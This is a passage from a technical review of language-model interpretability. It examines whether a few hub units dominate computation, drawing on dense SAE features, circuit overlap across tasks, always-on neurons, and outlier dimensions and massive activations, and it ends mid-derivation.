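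Zheng and colleagues do not report how far their hubs overlap with the outlier dimensions. In the nearest comparison, disabling the top 1% of dimensions by degree reduced accuracy more than disabling the top 1% by activation, so the two groups cannot be identical, though they may share many members. Comparing the two lists directly and recomputing the correlations without the first token would help to determine how much they overlap.

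The graphs contain information about how accurately the model predicts a text. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to the data, explained 86% of the variation in Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy between texts when fitted to the correlations, while a similar probe on the activations explained 42%. Part of the advantage may come from the number of inputs, since a layer with 896 dimensions has 896 activations but about 400,000 distinct correlations.

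When Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of connections, probes still explained more than 60% of the variation. This doesn't by itself show that a few units dominate, because the 1% refers to connections, not units. In a layer with 896 dimensions, 1% of the possible pairs is about 4,000 connections. If these were spread evenly, each dimension would have about nine and there would be no hubs.

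### Hubs made by geometry

Similarity graphs have the same weakness to a greater degree, because their edges need not correspond to any step in the computation. The clearest example is Hu's token network, which links tokens with similar input vectors. In an ideal power law with the network's exponent of 2.19, the top 1% of tokens would have 48% of the links. But matching random vectors produced a comparable tail, so even a share that large would not be evidence of learned hubs.

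Random vectors can produce hubs if they all lean somewhat in one common direction, because modest differences in their alignment with that direction lead to large differences in how many links they have. Let c(i) be the cosine similarity between vector i and the common direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the remaining parts of two random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the similarity between the vectors is close to c(i) × c(j). If the threshold for a link is 0.4, a vector with c = 0.8 links to every vector with c above 0.5, while a vector with c = 0.5 links only to those with c above 0.8, which may be very few.

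At the same average number of links, the largest connected group contained 2% to 13% of the tokens in the networks built from the trained vectors and 17% to 55% in those built from the random ones. Training had therefore produced many small, separate clusters rather than one network held together by hubs. Between 26% and 42% of the links joined tokens that differed only in capital letters or surrounding spaces, which explains some of the clusters, but the fragmentation remained after Hu merged these variants.

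Hu also tested whether the model depends on these links by slightly rotating every input vector of Qwen3-8B, keeping a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original. Rotating the vectors away from their tokens' neighbours deleted 92% of the graph's links, while a random rotation of the same size deleted 9%. The model remained fluent in both cases. On the two prompts that Hu tried, the two versions were indistinguishable in how repetitive their text was and how late in the model their predictions settled. Two prompts are a small sample, but the model evidently could generate ordinary text without most of the graph's links.

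### Small-world networks

A network can have a distinctive overall shape without having dominant hubs. In a small-world network, a node's neighbours tend to be connected to one another, yet only a few steps separate any two nodes. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, looked for this pattern among attention heads. They compared the heads' query vectors, which determine what each head looks for in other tokens, over 400 reasoning questions. They then linked the quarter of all pairs that were most similar and calculated a small-world index,

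SWI = (C / C_random) × (E / E_random)

where C is the average share of a head's neighbours that are linked to each other. E is the average of 1 divided by the number of steps between two heads, so it is high when paths are short. The random graphs in the comparison keep the degree of every head but rearrange the links.

An index of 1 means no more small-world structure than in the random graphs. In Pythia-6.9B, the index rose during training from 0.46 to 1.19 on the harder of two sets of questions, while the model's error fell. Six of the seven Pythia checkpoints were below 1, though one only barely. Across six Qwen and Llama models, the index ranged from 0.93 to 1.70 on the same set, and models with a higher index had lower error. The six models ranked in the same order by index as by size, so the index may reflect size or general quality more than anything specific to reasoning.

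The index does not measure hubs, because the random graphs have the same degrees as the real one, which largely cancels out the effect of an uneven degree distribution. Path length also has little room to vary when a quarter of all pairs have a direct link. E is then at most 0.625, the value when all the remaining pairs are two steps apart, and a random graph of several hundred heads with fairly even degrees should come close to that. An index well above 1 therefore comes mostly from clustering.

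A second measurement by Huang and colleagues bears more directly on whether a few heads hold the computation together. They divided the heads of Llama-3.2-3B into communities of similar heads and gave each head a bridge score,

bridge(i) = 1 − Σ (s(i,k) / s(i))²

where s(i,k) is the strength of head i's links to community k and s(i) is the total strength of its links. The score is 0 if all the links go to one community and rises as they spread over several. If the model relied on hubs to connect its communities, one would expect the most important heads to have high scores. The opposite was true. Among the quarter of heads with the greatest estimated importance, 89.3% had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest.

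This suggests that the important heads are specialists within one group of similar heads. But the links represent similarity, not communication, so a head could send information to many groups without resembling their members. Each head's importance was also only an estimate, based on gradients. The result is evidence from one model against one version of the idea that hubs integrate information across groups. It doesn't establish how the number of links varies from head to head.

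### Features that are active almost all the time

For SAE features, the most obvious candidates for hubs are those that are active on a large share of tokens, because they are active together with almost everything else. Researchers once suspected that these dense features were faults in the training of the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, counting a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. ("Latent" is another word for an SAE feature.)

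Researchers removed the directions of one layer's dense features from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new autoencoder learned dense features as before. Something in the model's residual stream must therefore be active most of the time.

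An autoencoder can exaggerate the number of hubs because its feature activations cannot be negative. It therefore needs two features pointing in opposite directions to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues found that most features active on more than 30% of tokens belonged to such a pair. In a co-activation graph, each pair would appear as two hubs, although it represents a single direction in the model.

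Some dense features regulate the model's computation more than they carry information. One group lies in directions that contribute almost nothing when the model converts its residual stream to logits. When Sun and colleagues removed a pair of these features, the model became more certain of its next token, but the effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation of the residual stream fixed. The pair therefore seems to adjust the model's confidence largely by changing the scale of everything else in the stream.

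Other dense features carry information about the input. In the early layers, some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence or paragraph. In the last layer, about a fifth of the dense features promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. In the middle layers, the meaning of some features appears to change with the text. In one document, a pair of these features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

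Sun and colleagues tested these changing meanings by strengthening one feature in a pair while the model wrote a continuation. A second language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs with the strongest results, the judge could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. So a feature can be active very often and still carry specific information, which an auditor who gave it one fixed label would miss. However, Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they measured how often features were active, not how many connections they had.

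The most frequently active features can account for a large share of total activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 features. For each input, they divided each feature's activation by the total activation of all features. The ten most frequent features accounted for 7.8% of total activation in the median autoencoder and more than 30% in some. The thirty most frequent, which are less than 1% of the features in even the smallest autoencoder, accounted for a median of 13.0%.

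This is more concentrated than the edges in the Geneformer map, where the top 1% have about 4%, though the two figures measure different things in different models. The concentration also depends on the autoencoder. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang compared dictionaries of the same size and design that differed in how many features could be active at once. In 17 of 18 comparisons, stricter limits tended to go with more activation in the leading features. Since the language model was the same throughout, some of the concentration must come from how the autoencoder divides the activations. The leading features were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate other features.

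### Interference in global feature graphs

A graph based on weights would avoid many of these problems. It can be built without text, so a feature would not look well connected just because it is frequent. The obstacle is interference, which means connections that the network doesn't use but that appear wherever the directions of two features overlap.

Each overlap is small, but the total can be very large. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, and 100 later features have real connections to it, each with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 50. Suppose also that a million unrelated later features point in random directions. Ignoring the sign, each overlaps with the first feature by about 0.012 on average. Together they add about 12,500, so interference makes up more than 99% of the feature's weighted degree.

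Adding up raw weights can also create false hubs. Doubling the length of a feature's vector would double its overlap with every other feature, and so double its weighted degree, without adding any connections. A ranking by weighted degree could therefore mostly reflect vector length.

In this idealised example, ignoring every connection weaker than 0.1 would remove almost all the interference. But real features do not point in random directions, and their accidental overlaps can be much larger, as with the game feature described earlier. The correction for co-activation that Ameisen and colleagues apply reduces the problem, but it also favours features that are active all the time, so these dense features could become the hubs of the corrected graph. Researchers then have to separate real connections from interference in the uncorrected graph and from the effects of frequent activation in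 the corrected one. Ameisen and colleagues still used global weights successfully to study how a model adds small numbers, where the relevant features are few and easy to recognise.

Attribution graphs avoid most of the interference by including only the features active on one prompt, but the number of edges a feature can have depends on its layer and token position. In the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature can write to every later MLP layer, so features in early layers have more possible targets than features near the output. Features on early tokens also have more possible targets, since they can influence all the tokens that follow. A fair count would compare each feature with others in the same layer and position.

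These graphs also show what information attention heads move between tokens, but not what made the heads attend to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the resulting graph. They suspect it mainly contributed by directing the attention of later tokens. A feature that specialised in directing attention could therefore have a lot of influence but very few edges in the graph.

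Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, mapped this missing part for features of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another. They calculated the query that feature i would produce in head h of the next layer and the key that feature j would produce, and combined them into a score,

s(i,j) = q(i) · k(j) / √(dimension of the head)

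They then converted the scores into shares of attention, as if attention were divided among all the features in the dictionary. A feature counted as a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten features that attended to it most gave it more than 25% of their attention on average.

Each head had few key hubs, but these differed between heads, so many features were key hubs for at least one head in the layer. This is evidence against a small set of hubs shared across the whole model. An auditor would have to identify each head's hubs separately.

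The key hubs did affect attention when the models processed real text. Liu and Deng removed each hub on a prompt where it was strongly active and compared the result with removing an ordinary feature of similar size at the same token. The median change in the attention that the token received was 9 to 37 times as large for the hub, depending on the model and layer. The definition of a hub is still loose, since a feature needs only ten strong connections out of many thousands to qualify. It also assumes that features compete with one another, although they are never all active together in practice. The number of hubs does not show how much of a layer's total attention they receive. None of the counts for language models described here gives the degrees of features in a transcoder or attribution graph, so the share of connections held by the top 1% of features in such a graph remains an open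 question.

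## Parts shared by the circuits of different tasks

A circuit contains only the units that matter for a particular behaviour, so comparing circuits across tasks is another way to test for hubs. If a few hubs do most of a model's computation, the same hubs should appear in the circuits for arithmetic, grammar and science questions.

However, two circuits can share units for different reasons. Li and Subramani describe earlier research in which two language tasks shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. The earlier researchers took this as a sign that the model uses one algorithm for both tasks, but those heads might be necessary for every task. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to compare unrelated tasks and check how removing the circuit for one affects performance on another.

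### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani ran this comparison on six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, working out which of two people receives an object, looking up an object's colour in a passage, and answering easy and hard science exam questions. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 examples with an altered version that has a different answer. They scored every unit on every example and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and again with individual MLP neurons.

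They did all this with both attribution methods mentioned earlier. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages gradients at five points between the altered input and the original. RelP (relevance patching) uses only one backward pass, with modified rules that keep the total attribution constant from layer to layer.

The circuits of individual examples differ, so a task's circuit depends on a consensus threshold P. The task circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least a fraction P of the example circuits. At P = 50%, a head found in 600 of the 1,000 example circuits belongs to S, and a head found in 400 does not. The next step is to measure how much of each example circuit these recurring units cover:

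Reuse@P = average over examples of |S ∩ C(i)| / |C(i)|

where C(i) is the circuit of example i and the bars count units. If each example circuit were a random tenth of the model, almost no unit would appear in half of them, and Reuse@50% would be close to zero.

Li and Subramani tested whether the recurring units matter by setting them all to zero and measuring accuracy on 200 new examples. For comparison, they removed a random set of units from the rest of the model, matched as described earlier. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses without the recurring units than without the random set, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy.

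Neither measure shows whether a circuit is particular to its task. For that they calculate a specificity gap for each task A:

gap(A) = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks B

where D(A, B) is the fall in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, after removing the circuit of task B. The gap is large if a task suffers most from losing its own circuit. It is near zero if any other task's circuit does as much damage, as one would expect if all the circuits contained the same hubs.

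The results at a 50% threshold, across five models, depend heavily on the size of the unit:

| Units | Attribution method | Median Reuse@50% | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

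Mean ablation gave similar specificity gaps, so the contrast does not come from the use of zeros.

The evidence for hubs looks strong at the level of heads and MLP blocks. The same components recur from example to example, and with EAP-IG circuits, removing another task's circuit lowers a task's accuracy about as much as removing its own. Components that appear in the circuits of all 1,000 examples make up 38.5% of an average EAP-IG circuit.

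In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 of the 700 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. These are 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and 3 of its 672 attention heads. One of the three heads directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text and 10% to the body of the prompt. The marker is an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention although it has little relevant content.

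Another of the three heads gave 74% of its attention to the body, much of it to whatever the task was about, such as the digits in a sum or the names in a sentence. The third divided its attention between the beginning marker and the body. These figures come from only 16 prompts per task, but they suggest the shared heads have general roles.

Li and Subramani also removed the shared and unshared parts of each pair of circuits separately. Removing the shared components caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Removing components found in only one of the two circuits usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task. For addition, however, removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

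### Why large units look like hubs

Much of this overlap arises because the units are large. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components, and an example circuit contains 24 components. On the addition task, the average EAP-IG circuit had 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22. When attribution ranks MLP blocks above nearly all the heads, the circuits for any two tasks will therefore be almost identical.

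A block can rank highly because it combines the effects of thousands of neurons (9,216 in Gemma 2 2B). If two tasks each relied on a random 1% of the model's neurons, each would use about 92 neurons in every block, but they would share only about one of them. Every block would still belong to both circuits, and removing any block would damage both tasks.

Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap may arise because MLP blocks perform operations that all later computation depends on, such as storing knowledge or converting tokens into a useful form. But removing a whole block removes both its general-purpose and its task-specific neurons, so the results cannot distinguish this explanation from the previous one.

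The random control is also weak for these circuits. A circuit with 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks leaves only two for the control, so the control must either consist mostly of heads or be much smaller. The high necessity of these circuits in the Gemma models may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads.

### Neurons and features

Most of the sharing disappears when the units are neurons. Reuse is already low at the 50% threshold, falls below 2% at 75%, and is effectively zero at 85%. The core shared across tasks is nearly empty if it includes only neurons that appear in every example.

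A small share of the neurons can still have a large effect on one task. In Gemma 2 2B, an average of 2,242 neurons, or 0.9% of the total, appear in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples. They make up 9.4% of each example's circuit, about ten times their share of all neurons. Removing them reduced accuracy much more than removing random neurons did, with a mean necessity of 0.57. But these neurons differ from task to task, so they are not hubs for the model as a whole.

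The overlap between tasks is greater than chance but small. The addition circuit in this model has 851 neurons and shares an average of 25 with the circuit of another task. Random sets of the same sizes would share about nine. Only the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark, had circuits that overlapped much. Across the five models, the EAP-IG and RelP neuron circuits for these two sets shared 35% to 56% of their combined neurons, while no other pair of tasks exceeded 19%.

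In Gemma 2 2B, four of the tasks lost between 26% and 31% of their accuracy when another task's neuron circuit was removed. The cause could be a few shared neurons, or it could be the number of neurons removed at once, since the largest circuit, for the colour task, has about 6,900. Li and Subramani removed the shared part separately only for heads and MLP blocks. Removing only the shared neurons would show whether a very small shared set has a large effect.

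A unit can also recur without being needed for the correct answer. For the task about two people, Li and Subramani removed the 256 sparse autoencoder features that recurred in at least half of the examples, and Gemma 2 2B still answered every question correctly. When they instead removed each example's own top features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence's template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

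On the other tasks, feature circuits in this model behaved much like neuron circuits, though they were about a tenth the size. The mean specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Features recurred somewhat more than neurons, covering 17.3% of each example circuit, and most of the difference came from addition. None of the tasks required several steps or a long answer, so these results don't show whether longer reasoning shares more neurons or features.

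### Disagreement between attribution methods

Every list of shared parts depends on the attribution method. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP share only 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks (the Jaccard overlap), while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks share 56% on average. The choice of method therefore changes the list of components more than the choice of task does. For neurons, the overlap between methods is only 16%.

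The shared core of 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B was found only with EAP-IG. RelP generally selects more heads and fewer MLP blocks, and its circuits overlap less across tasks. Their average overlap is about 0.38 when a component must appear in at least half of the examples, but nearly zero when it must appear in all of them, partly because few components meet that requirement. A researcher who used RelP might conclude that there is no universal core.

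It is unclear which method to trust. The EAP-IG circuits have much higher necessity, although the weakness of the control may explain some of the difference in the Gemma models. But RelP had a slightly lower error when Arora and colleagues compared the methods on a benchmark of five tasks in Llama 3.1. They measured how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, and the average error was 0.08 for RelP, 0.10 for EAP-IG and 0.74 for random circuits.

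The contrast between large and small units is better supported than any particular list of units, because it appears with both methods. Noise in the attributions could make neurons seem to recur less than they do, but it would not easily explain why removing a task's own neurons harms performance on that task so much more than removing another task's neurons.

### Cores within one task and between kinds of task

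Circuits can vary even when the task stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In this task, the model sees a sequence of tokens, then other tokens, then the beginning of the sequence again, and must predict the token that came next the first time. The study used four versions of the task built from tokens of different frequencies, plus a control version that mixed them.

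They used ACDC, which tests each connection between components by replacing its signal with the signal from an altered input. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC deletes the connection. This takes much more computation than attribution, but in models larger than 160 million parameters, the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2% to 15%.

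Bayat Makou and colleagues call the connections found in all five versions the universal core. It made up 65.5% of all connections found in the smallest model but 15.4% in the largest. By itself, it recovered 71.4% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 13.7% in the largest. This might suggest that larger models use different circuits for common and rare tokens.

Further tests pointed to a different explanation. Connections shared by most versions, but not necessarily all, recovered at least 99% of the circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. Adding the connections found in only one version to the universal core improved accuracy almost as much on the other versions as on that one. Repeating the procedure on a single version also gave a different circuit each time. In the largest model, two such circuits shared 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with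 36.6% for circuits from different versions.

Several sets of connections can therefore do the same job, and the procedure picks one of them partly by chance, so a small overlap between circuits does not prove that each is specialised. A large overlap here would not reveal general hubs either, because all five versions involve copying.

Here too, the result depends on whether one counts components or connections. The universal core included 48% to 91% of the circuits' components, but a smaller share of their connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues let each selected component keep all its outgoing connections, the circuits' measured accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points. A list of shared components can therefore look like a complete account of the computation because it includes many connections that the method did not select.

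*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looks for a core shared by the circuits for different grammatical tasks. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a language network, a set of regions that respond to language in general but not to mathematics or reasoning. If language models had an equivalent, these circuits should overlap strongly with one another and much less with circuits for reasoning or factual knowledge.

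Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in five models on five grammatical or other formal tasks and five reasoning or knowledge tasks. Circuits for formal tasks had little overlap with circuits for reasoning and knowledge, and they did not overlap especially strongly with one another either. This is evidence against both a single language network and a set of hubs that dominates every circuit. It appears to conflict with the high overlap that Li and Subramani found among attention heads and MLP blocks. One likely reason is that Hanna and colleagues traced connections as well as components, and two circuits can use the same components but connect them differently.

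They found a clearer division when they ran one task with only the circuit for another. Circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than reasoning and knowledge tasks, while circuits for reasoning and knowledge tasks performed other tasks in their own group better than formal ones. As in the copying experiments, circuits that share few parts can evidently still partly perform each other's tasks. If the same hubs dominated computation in both groups, one would expect circuits from one group to perform the other group's tasks better than they did.

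### Neurons that appear in every circuit

A few neurons recur across unrelated tasks. Arora and colleagues traced neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for state capitals, addition and other tasks, and found 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. They excluded these neurons by hand because the neurons are always active and so did not seem useful for understanding any particular task. Each of the 12 is in a different layer, and together they make up less than 0.003% of the model's neurons.

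*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from the base version of the same model. Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts, drawn mainly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they listed the five neurons with the highest attribution in each of the first 30 layers, 150 neurons in all. Seventeen neurons were listed for more than 20% of prompts, and they call these "always on". They name four of them, and three of those are also among the 12 that Arora and colleagues excluded: neuron 4786 in layer 2, neuron 7012 in layer 5 and neuron 4208 in layer 13.

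Such an overlap is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence, because each layer has 14,336 neurons. Each always-on neuron appears on more than a fifth of the lists, so together they fill between 3.4 and 17 of the 150 places on an average list. That is 2% to 11% of the places, at least 500 times the share they would have if all neurons appeared equally often. The other neurons still fill at least 89% of the places.

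Part of this prominence may come from how researchers calculate attribution. Both teams multiplied a neuron's activation by a gradient, which in effect compares the neuron with zero. A neuron that always has the same large value can therefore score highly on every prompt. Li and Subramani instead multiplied the gradient by the difference between a neuron's activations on the original and altered inputs, which would be zero for such a neuron. This may be one reason their shared core of neurons is nearly empty.

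### Neuron communities

Shilov and colleagues mainly aimed to find groups of neurons that work together on many prompts. They linked neurons that appeared on the same lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups, called communities, and kept those with at most 128 neurons.

They tested each community on new prompts by removing neurons and measuring how far the model's predictions moved from the original. The measure they used, KL divergence, is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. A community had to pass three tests in the same layer or set of layers:

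- removing the community changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7);
- removing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones also changes it substantially;
- removing all of them except the community and the always-on neurons changes it very little (at most 0.2).

One community helps the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested six of its neurons, in six different layers, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Removing the six produced a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six plus four always-on neurons, and removing all other MLP neurons in the six layers, produced a divergence of 0.053. Keeping only the four always-on neurons produced a divergence of 3.15.

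The always-on neurons were therefore not enough to produce this behaviour, and a handful of specialised neurons accounted for nearly all of the shortfall. These tests keep the always-on neurons whenever they remove the rest of a layer, so they do not show how much damage removing the always-on neurons would do.

Individual members varied widely in importance. When only this community and the always-on neurons remained in the six layers, removing any one of the community's six neurons had almost no effect. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

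At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. This fell to 6.7% for communities of at most 16 neurons, and to 3.3% when a community had to pass in at least 12 layers together. Some of these passes could be accidental, since communities with shuffled members covered 2.9% of prompts in a smaller comparison, where the real communities covered 9.9%. A pass also explains only what certain layers contribute to a prediction.

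A few communities accounted for much of this coverage. With one setting of the algorithm, communities covered 5.7% of prompts, and ten of them covered about 1.5%, roughly a quarter of the total. More than 5,000 communities passed on at least ten prompts each. Those that handle grammar made up only 2.9% of the classified communities but covered 15.3% of the explained prompts. Functions that are common in ordinary text are useful on more prompts, which could largely explain this concentration.

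The method would tend to miss hubs that belong to many communities. For each setting, the algorithm assigns a neuron to only one community. The correction for frequency also weakens the links of common neurons, and the researchers later remove the always-on neurons from the communities. The method examines only the last token of each prompt. The remaining 90% of prompts may depend on larger groups of neurons, on neurons at earlier tokens, or on small groups that the algorithm failed to find.

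## Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks

Some units have far larger activations than the rest, so researchers can find them without mapping the network's connections. They run the trained model on ordinary text and record its activations. Between 2021 and 2024, they described three kinds of extreme values: outlier dimensions, outlier features and massive activations. The largest values usually occur at attention sinks.

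### Outlier dimensions in BERT

BERT is an older transformer that fills in missing words, so each token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. It normalises the residual stream after each block, whereas most current models normalise it before. The final step of every BERT layer is therefore

y(j) = γ(j) × x(j) + β(j)

where x(j) is the normalised value of coordinate j. Training sets the scale γ(j) and the bias β(j), which are the same for every token.

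Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for residual dimensions in which both parameters lie at least three standard deviations from their layer's mean in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, two of the 768 dimensions met these criteria, 308 and 381. The repetition across layers matters because about two of 768 normally distributed values would lie that far from the mean by chance in any one layer. The other five BERT-type models had two or three outlier dimensions each, though Kovaleva and colleagues had to loosen the criteria for two of those models.

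These parameters visibly affect the activations: up to 95% of the tokens in a collection of Wikipedia articles had abnormally large values in the outlier dimensions. Dimension 308 had large values in most layers, and dimension 381 had them mainly in layers 7 to 10. The large values remained when Kovaleva and colleagues set the corresponding input weights to zero, so they did not come from the input vectors.

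The size of an outlier depends partly on how common the token is. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) compared each token's values in BERT's dimensions 308 and 381 with the token's frequency in text similar to the model's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random dimensions. For dimension 308 it was strong in the early layers and then faded, while for dimension 381 it peaked in the middle layers. RoBERTa, a related model, had one outlier dimension with each pattern.

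Puccetti and colleagues also connected the outliers to attention. In many BERT heads, nearly every token attends to the same few targets, often punctuation or the special markers at the beginning and end of the text. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with larger outlier values generally received more attention from the other tokens, although some correlations in the first and last layers were negative. Random dimensions showed no such relation.

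An image transformer also had two outlier dimensions, but a model of protein sequences and a model of audio had none. Puccetti and colleagues suggest this is because those last two have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, and so no long tail of rare ones. This fits the argument from Zipf's law, but the two models differ from BERT in many other ways.

### Outlier features in larger models

Engineers found similar values when they tried to shrink large models by storing each number in 8 bits. This format has 127 steps on either side of zero. The largest value in a group sets the step size, so a single outlier can erase the information in the other values in that group. If the largest value is 60, for example, each step is about 0.47, and every number smaller than about 0.24 in magnitude becomes zero.

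Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, studied these values in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. They call them outlier features, though "feature" here means a residual dimension and not a direction found by a sparse autoencoder. To count, a dimension must reach a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. Ordinary values usually lie between −3.5 and 3.5. Five of the models belong to one family, which Meta trained:

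| Parameters | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| 1.3 billion | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% |

In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six of the model's 4,096 dimensions (about 0.15%).

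Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden spread of outliers between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. However, their 6-billion-parameter model is GPT-J, which a different organisation trained with different software. The Meta family has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so it cannot show how abrupt the change is. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same figures against prediction error instead of size, the outliers spread gradually as the error fell.

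Most outlier dimensions are always positive or always negative. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, half of the values in the most common one lay between −44 and −35. These values look like a large constant with some variation around it, but the variation is still substantial, since this nine-unit interval is wider than the whole usual range of the other dimensions.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines single activations instead of whole dimensions. It defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In a few short sentences processed by LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations in a layer were massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. In LLaMA2-70B, some activations exceeded 15,000.

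Massive activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and at very few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur in dimensions 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". The values appear abruptly over a single layer and then barely change. In LLaMA2-7B they emerge in layer 2 and last until layer 30 of 32.

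Massive activations are extremely dominant in size. Sun, Chen and colleagues list the largest activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, along with the values at several lower ranks, which put bounds on the total. If the layer had 40,000 activations, as in their examples, the top four accounted for at least 96% of the sum of squares and between 17% and 44% of the sum of magnitudes, because the other 39,996 magnitudes add up. The share of squares is more relevant to the computation, because normalisation depends on squares. Neither share measures information, and the two dimensions containing the top four activations have unremarkable values at most tokens.

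The three phenomena differ mainly in how many tokens they affect:

| | Outlier dimensions | Outlier features | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | BERT-base | 6.7-billion model | LLaMA2-7B |
| Dimensions | 2 of 768 | 6 of 4,096 | 2 of 4,096 |
| Tokens | up to 95% | 75% | 1 or 2 per text |
| Layers | at least half of 12 | all | about 2 to 30 of 32 |
| What must be large | scale and bias parameters | values above 6 | single values above 100 |

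Sun, Chen and colleagues used the definition of outlier features from Dettmers and colleagues and found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None was in a dimension with massive activations. The definitions partly explain this, because in their texts of 4,096 tokens, an outlier feature must be large at about 246 tokens, while a massive activation in these models appears at one or two.

The phenomena still overlap in other ways. Dimension 2100 of LLaMA2-13B has both massive activations and an unusually large normalisation weight, the kind of parameter Kovaleva and colleagues used to define outliers. Both phenomena also appear in image models. CLIP and DINOv2 have massive activations in their later layers, at patches that vary from image to image. MAE has none, but one of its dimensions is large at every token, much like an outlier dimension in BERT.

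### How one block creates the spike

Three studies from 2026 explain where massive activations come from. The process begins in an early MLP block. In most current models, each MLP neuron j has two input vectors, g(j) and u(j), and one output vector, d(j). For a normalised input h, the block adds

m = Σ SiLU(g(j) · h) × (u(j) · h) × d(j)

to the residual stream, where the sum runs over all the neurons. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. If g(j) and u(j) both point in roughly the same direction as h, the two factors grow together. Doubling the input along that direction then quadruples the neuron's output.

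Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, used this property to explain the spikes in Llama 2 7B. They treated SiLU as if it left its input unchanged, which reduces the block's output in dimension k to approximately

m(k) ≈ λ(k) × (s · h)²

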